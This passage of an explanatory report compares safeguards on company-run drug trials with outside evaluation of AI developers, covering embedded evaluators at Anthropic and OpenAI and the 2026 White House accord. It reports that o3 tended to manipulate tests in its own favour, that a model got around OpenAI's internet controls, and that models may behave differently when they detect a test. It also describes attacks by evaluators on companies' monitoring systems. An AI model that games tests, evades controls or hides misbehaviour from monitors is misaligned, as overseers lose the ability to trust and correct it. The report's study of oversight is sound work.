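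Separation could also slow repairs. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering update quickly because it controlled both the model and the product. If another company had run ChatGPT, it could have restored the previous version only if its contract allowed that, and it would have needed OpenAI to retrain the model. Contracts could set deadlines for repairs and require both sides to share records of faults. Common ownership doesn't guarantee fast repairs, as X's slow response to Grok's images showed.

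## Drug trials run by the companies that sell the drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug still usually designs, pays for and runs the trials used to decide whether the drug can be sold. Governments and medical journals have let companies keep running the trials but removed their control over some decisions, and researchers have spent decades measuring the bias that remains.

### Why the seller runs the trial

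Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, judges the evidence. If the government ran the trials itself, taxpayers would pay to test many drugs that fail, while companies kept the profits from those that succeed. Companies also know their own drugs best, including how to make them, which doses harmed animals and which side effects to look for.

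Several safeguards limit what the company can do with this position:

- Registration. Before a trial starts, the company enters its design and main outcome in a public registry, usually ClinicalTrials.gov. Leading journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse unregistered trials, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many drug trials.
- Agreed endpoints. An endpoint is the measurement that decides whether a trial has succeeded, such as the number of deaths. The company sends the FDA its plan in advance and usually settles the endpoint of a decisive trial with the agency's reviewers.
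- Ethics boards. A board weighs the risks to patients and checks what the company will tell them. It can refuse to let the trial begin.
- Data-monitoring boards. While patients and doctors still don't know who is getting the drug, a small group of experts compares the results so far. It can advise the company to stop if the drug is plainly harmful, or so effective that withholding it would be wrong.
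- Inspections. FDA staff visit a sample of the hospitals and clinics involved and compare their records with the company's data. The FDA also acts on failures to protect patients. In July 2026 it warned a company that had not told people enough about the trial they were in, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure*, from a society for regulatory professionals.
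- Re-analysis. The company hands over the data on each patient, and FDA statisticians do their own calculations.

The company still chooses the research question, the dose and the treatment its drug is compared with. It usually appoints the data-monitoring board, and some ethics boards are businesses that depend on companies' fees, so both kinds of board can face the same pressure as Gujarat's pollution auditors.

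### How much bias remains

In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to settle whether sponsorship affected those results.

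Ordinary quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and keeping track of patients, and better on blinding (hiding who is receiving which treatment). An auditor with a checklist of good practice would have passed them. The company may have biased its study at the design stage, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival.

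In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own ratings of its evidence, which were moderate for results and low for conclusions. Part of the difference between sponsored and other studies could be innocent, since a company may drop its weaker drugs before paying for a large trial. But that would not explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often.

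Recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Researchers probably cite successes more than failures, so both figures may be higher than for trials in general. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available to others.

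### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

A company that applies for approval of a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug to the FDA, which already has the trial plans. The company can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency, but it can keep the results out of the journals that doctors read.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happened, updating a 2008 study by Turner's group. For each trial in the FDA's files, the researchers looked for a journal article and checked whether the article's main result agreed with the FDA's verdict. The table gives the drugs' effect as the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations.

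| | 12 drugs approved 1987–2002 | 4 drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of these, openly reported in a journal | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Average effect, FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals accurately reported nearly all the successful trials. For the older drugs, they accurately reported only four of the 37 unsuccessful trials. Companies left some of the rest unpublished and presented others as successes. The effects of individual drugs were 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

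Reporting improved for the newer drugs, but companies still did not openly report eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials. They never published six of these, and the other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared together in a single positive paper, which used a different method from the FDA's to account for patients who had dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials using the FDA's results, they found no statistically significant benefit. The FDA's analysis mattered because the paper's result depended on a technical choice that few doctors would have noticed.

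The list of newer trials also suggests that registration helps. Eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials have a registry number, and companies published all eight, six of them openly as failures. Companies published one of the seven without a number. The unregistered trials may mostly date from a time when companies hid failures more freely, so this comparison can't show that registration led companies to publish. Turner and colleagues think changes in policy played a major part in the improvement but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

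The FDA had the unpublished results all along, so giving a regulator access to results does not by itself inform the public. The agency publishes its reviews of drugs it approves and has begun publishing its rejection letters for drugs it has not approved. RAPS reported that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing these letters breaks the FDA's own regulations.

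### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

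Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a registered outcome, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000.

The comparison cannot prove that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI had also become more closely involved, with a direct role in nearly 80% of the later trials.

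Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher competition for the later drugs as an explanation, because researchers used placebos about as often in both periods. Another possible explanation is that later trials counted deaths and heart attacks rather than measures that are easier to improve, such as blood pressure. But by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, seven of the 14 earlier trials that counted such events found a benefit.

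ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding. Registration therefore came too late to influence how researchers originally designed most of these trials, although it could still have restrained what they reported. The trials were also publicly funded, and a company with a drug to sell might respond differently to registration.

### Results that never appear

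A registry reveals missing results only if somebody checks it. US law generally gives researchers one year after a trial ends to post a summary. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had posted results, whether on time or late. Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors.

The FDA's review found no results for 29.6% of the trials past their reporting deadline, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026). That figure covers all sponsors, and companies may again report results more often than average. For one class of diabetes drugs, *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that researchers had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered, though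 not necessarily on time.

The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone in at least five years, RAPS reported in spring 2026. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials (FDA, 2026). In October it sent formal notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

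The journals got faster results with a simpler penalty, which was refusing to publish unregistered trials. After they announced this policy, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. Researchers wanted to publish, and the journals did not have to take anyone to court.

### A regulator funded by drug companies

Drug companies pay fees that fund most of the FDA's work on their applications. Congress introduced the fees in 1992 because reviews were slow. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* reports that fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on reviewing drugs in fiscal year 2025, or 77%. For the whole FDA, which also regulates food and tobacco, fees from all industries make up about 52% of the 2026 budget, based on figures in Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug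 Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

A drug company has less power over the FDA than a bond issuer has over a rating agency. It can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, and it pays the application fee whether or not the drug is approved. Approving another drug also brings the FDA little extra money, even though about 80% of the fees come from annual charges on drugs already approved. A legal formula sets the total that the FDA aims to collect, so a new approval mostly spreads that total over more products.

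The industry has more influence as a group, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and the FDA first negotiates the terms with companies. Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describe these talks as covering the review process, with "No discussion of policy". In the latest round, companies pressed for slower fee growth and more accountability for how the agency spends the money, according to FDA minutes. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency would lose its authority to collect the fees, as the biotechnology lobby group BIO (2026) points out.

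Reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, whereas the median approval now takes 12 months for a standard application and eight for a priority one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees with the entire speedup.

It is less clear whether the FDA also became more lenient. GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a small difference. But the fees came with review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed their data.

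The FDA still turns companies down. According to its preliminary figures, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from the 2024 financial year on the first attempt. These rates can't show whether its standards have slipped, because companies may now submit better or worse applications. Carpenter's results, if correct, are a stronger argument against tight deadlines than against fees, because a regulator funded entirely by taxes could also rush its decisions.

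### Counterparts for AI models

Each of these safeguards has a possible equivalent for a developer that tests its own model:

| Safeguard in drug trials | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Public registration | The developer records a safety test with an outside body before running it |
| Agreed endpoint | An outside body agrees in advance what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many |
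| Ethics board | People outside the product team must approve experiments on users, such as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattery update |
| Data-monitoring board | Outsiders see reports of harm while the developer releases a model in stages, and can call for a halt |
| Site inspection | Examiners compare the reported results with the developer's logs and rerun a random sample of tests |
| Re-analysis of patient data | The developer hands over raw transcripts, and outsiders grade them again |

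A registered test would need a precise record of the version of the model and its safeguards, the number of prompts, the grading method and the score that would delay release. The outside body could keep dangerous prompts confidential. The developer would have to report the result by a deadline, even if it had abandoned the test.

The benefit could be large. In the opening example, the independent assessor passed only 20% of unsafe systems, and a pass raised an outsider's confidence that a system was safe from 80% to 95%. Suppose a developer secretly takes that test five times, with independent results, and reports only a pass. An unsafe system then has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and the reported pass raises confidence to only about 86%. If outsiders could see the other four attempts, they could take those into account.

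Registration would be easier to cheat in AI, however. A developer can run many tests privately in an afternoon and register only those it knows the model will pass, whereas a drug company can't cheaply rehearse a trial on thousands of patients. The outside body could prevent this by writing new prompts for the registered run, or by requiring the developer's systems to log every earlier run automatically.

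Raw transcripts would contain every prompt, answer and action from a test, including runs that crashed or timed out. The developer has to decide how to count those runs, as a drug company must decide how to count patients who drop out. With the transcripts, an outsider could check whether a different choice would change the test's result. Outsiders could also grade the answers with other companies' models, to limit the effect of a model favoring its own answers. Transcripts of artificial tests contain little private information about users, so developers could share them more easily than drug companies can share medical records.

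Somebody would have to enforce these rules, as with missing trial results. Given the journals' success, one option is to ask large customers, such as governments and hospitals, to ignore any safety claim based on an unregistered test.

### Where the comparison fails

A pill's ingredients stay much the same after approval, but OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality with one update in April 2025. An AI regulator would need to decide which updates require a new test. If each decision took 12 months, the developer would often have replaced the model before the regulator decided.

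Medicine also relies on studies done after approval, and these often run late. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports on an analysis that found hundreds of them behind schedule. But a study described by RAPS in July 2026 found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it covered. Both findings may be right, since a study can finish years late. That delay would matter more for a chatbot that reaches hundreds of millions of people within weeks.

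AI safety also has no settled endpoint. Doctors agree that a heart drug should prevent deaths, and they have standard scales even for depression. An examiner can count how often Grok agrees to undress someone in a photograph, but nobody has an accepted measure of whether a model would resist its developer's control. Registering a poor measure would make it harder to manipulate but no more valid. Doctors in the 1980s gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which is on Kaplan and Irvin's list, then found that patients taking the drugs were more likely to die.

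Finally, unlike a pill, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, using more prompts and keeping an honest registry will only produce a more precise measurement of that good behaviour. Examiners can make tests more realistic and compare the results with what the model does for ordinary users, but they need the developer's usage logs to make that comparison.

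## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Drug companies have to give the FDA their trial plans and their data on each patient, but outside testers of AI models have mostly had to accept whatever the developer offered them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded evaluators, who can use some of the models, tools and records that employees use. Both companies still decided whom to invite and kept some power over what the evaluators could publish.

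### Outside testing before autumn 2026

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, these covered anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the contract itself. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, whatever they found, though some declined. By default, it gave them models that it intended to release or considered ready for use.

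The outside tester METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. It warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

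Even a long test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that the danger often depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A tester who receives only the model can't examine that monitoring or those procedures.

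Confidentiality can also mislead people about who funded a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved even 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

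Epoch said its contract had stopped it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and it admitted that it should have pushed harder to tell the contributors. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was holding some back as a check. No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had used a different version, more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own test. A developer that holds the questions can also benefit without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model, so readers needed to know about OpenAI's access to judge the score.

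### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and asked other leading developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

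Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman soon promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies then signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

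### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced its first embedded team in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six people from METR received company computers and desks, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also named two other evaluators: SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

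Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they behave as Anthropic intends.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Apollo and Transluce will each examine part of OpenAI's work on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

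The table compares three of the teams whose terms are public in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main question | How risky Anthropic's models and practices are | Whether models try to escape their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
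| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, and relevant training data | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto the conclusions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

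All three teams can see far more than a typical tester could in 2025. Transluce, for example, can read the models' raw written reasoning and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it couldn't see.

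The evaluators' access may differ most from an employee's in whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

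These limits matter because people inside a company know things that are not in any report. Investigators learned from Merrill's emails what its analysts really thought of the shares they recommended. An evaluator without access to internal messages would probably have seen only the published ratings. An employee who thinks a safety test was rigged is also less likely to speak up if the company will hear about it.

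OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI's choice of partners and was glad that it had acted voluntarily. But he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge, which was stronger. Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI was backing away from it, though he hoped the pilot would lead to something better. Transluce itself rejects the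 description "employee-like", which supports his conclusion that the programme falls short. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, since it has agreed with Transluce to plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access.

### Money and other ties

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would resemble the common fund that paid Gujarat's auditors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a team built around a $1 billion plan would have a lot to lose. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so its consultants may want good relations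 with developers whom its evaluators criticise, a problem similar to the one Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR said in its August funding update that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can risk offending a developer more easily than a small firm that depends on fees.

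Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may be valuable, but it is closer to hiring a specialist than to getting an outside evaluation.

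Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times before someone moves between a developer and a body that evaluates it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. Without them, an evaluator could judge a company's models while hoping for a job there, or judge work they did there a few months earlier.

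Banning evaluators from owning shares in AI companies does not remove conflicts of interest that arise from friendships. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with equally close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the work. METR also has connections to OpenAI. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

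Gyges is right that these ties would worry an auditor, but they are hard to avoid. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked together. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would leave evaluators who are independent but easier to fool. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help more, especially if one repeated part of another's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

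OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has good reason to be careful about security. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But a company could use the same power to keep out someone it expects to be a harsh critic.

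### Who decides what the public reads

METR gained more independence from Anthropic during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of METR's review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms remove Anthropic's veto over METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore learn more from the next favourable review, because Anthropic could not have suppressed an unfavourable one.

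OpenAI's terms also protect some criticism. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it could not assess. But it can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours and careless remarks, but a truthful warning from an engineer might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

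The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. In September, a model got around OpenAI's internet controls, and OpenAI later abandoned that model. If Transluce had been examining it, Transluce could not have published its results unless OpenAI released the model. The most dangerous models may be the ones a company decides not to sell, so this rule could hide the findings people most need.

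Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation, which is also the final point of appeal for disputes. Transluce must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the matter to executives and the committee, or raise it with the committee directly. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee's chair is one of the two who do not. It is useful for the committee to see an unredacted report because it can halt a release, but it is part of the organisation being evaluated.

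Developers also want time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. OpenAI asked for this in principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). A delay makes sense when a report would teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. But without a deadline, the company could postpone the report until nobody cared about the model. A good report would describe the original fault as well as the repair, because a company that often repairs serious faults at the last minute has a problem with its process.

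Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions, to help readers compare the conditions of different assessments without reading each contract.

### What the evaluators have found

On 5 November, METR published the first major result of its deeper access to Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speedup matters because a company whose models improve their successors may have less and less time to notice a dangerous one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that AI was probably making Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

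METR could compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately, and Brinsa describes the difference. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

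Anthropic's public statement was accurate by the company's central estimate, and the company had not hidden a disaster. But a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" might have imagined a speedup of 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the speedup might already have passed 2. No outsider could have corrected that impression without seeing the private report.

The difference also affected a safety judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

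Readers had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, and a company protecting commercial secrets would also want such redactions. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

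Outsiders have also tested the systems meant to catch misbehaving models. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. Both companies allowed METR to publicise that their monitoring had faults. These tests also give developers results they can use immediately, which may explain why companies have been willing to host them.

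The public will wait longer for results from OpenAI's new pilots. Transluce's six-week pilot began in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027. Apollo plans two reports and has chosen specific claims to test, including that training did not encourage models to subvert controls and that models have not tried to subvert them during internal use. Such claims are useful because an evaluator could find evidence that they are false.

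### How much assurance this provides

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a particular audit deserves:

- AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the starting point for all of the most capable AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
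- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining more of the company's systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 adds enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because its staff can see internal systems and compare private documents with public ones. But its November assessment covered only one kind of risk, so it was not yet an audit of the whole company. METR and Apollo's work at OpenAI falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because they can examine training and internal use only within limits OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce's pilot is nearer to AAL-1, with unusually good access to a narrow subject. Accenture's assignment is broad enough for AAL-2, but its level will depend on how much its staff can check for themselves. None of these arrangements approaches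 AAL-4, since the developers still control the systems that hold the evidence.

The evaluations also leave out some familiar harms. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Adam Raine's parents could not learn from them how ChatGPT responds today when its moderation software flags a teenager's messages.

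### The need for another invitation

Brundage and colleagues also note that outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator softened or withheld a negative finding. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to do so, even if the work is unpaid. Transluce will probably write its first report while still settling the terms of its second assessment with OpenAI. Without lying, it might choose a milder word or leave out a suspicion it couldn't quite prove.

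METR's record is some evidence against this worry. In a review published in May 2026, METR said Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It criticised a small staff survey and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

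METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also agreed in November that the risk had been low. METR may have been right both times. A harder test of its independence will come when it thinks a model Anthropic wants to release is too dangerous. Anthropic can ignore METR's advice and, as Gyges points out, can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

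## The White House accord and the rival plans for AI auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give evaluators access, and either company could end the arrangement. On 29 September 2026 they and four other companies promised President Donald Trump that they would use outside auditors or evaluators, but no law makes them keep that promise. Rival plans would give the auditors legal backing by setting up an industry regulator like the one for American stockbrokers, having the government license private inspectors, or making insurance compulsory.

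### The four commitments

Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his administration's name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The signed text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its terms. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

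1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
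4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversees the response.

The third commitment is limited because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended could have reported the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September 2026. The flattery update of April 2025 would have been harder to catch, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and all its existing controls could have worked as designed while the update went out.

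The first commitment also doesn't mention the harms in the Grok and Raine cases. A company could add sexualised images or conversations about suicide to what its controls monitor, and its auditor could then check those controls. But a company that left them out could still claim to have kept the commitment.

The fourth commitment depends on what makes a director independent. Stock exchange rules mostly define independence as having no job or significant business relationship with the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so a director who meets that definition still needs his support to stay on the board.

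### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. The dates appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
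|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
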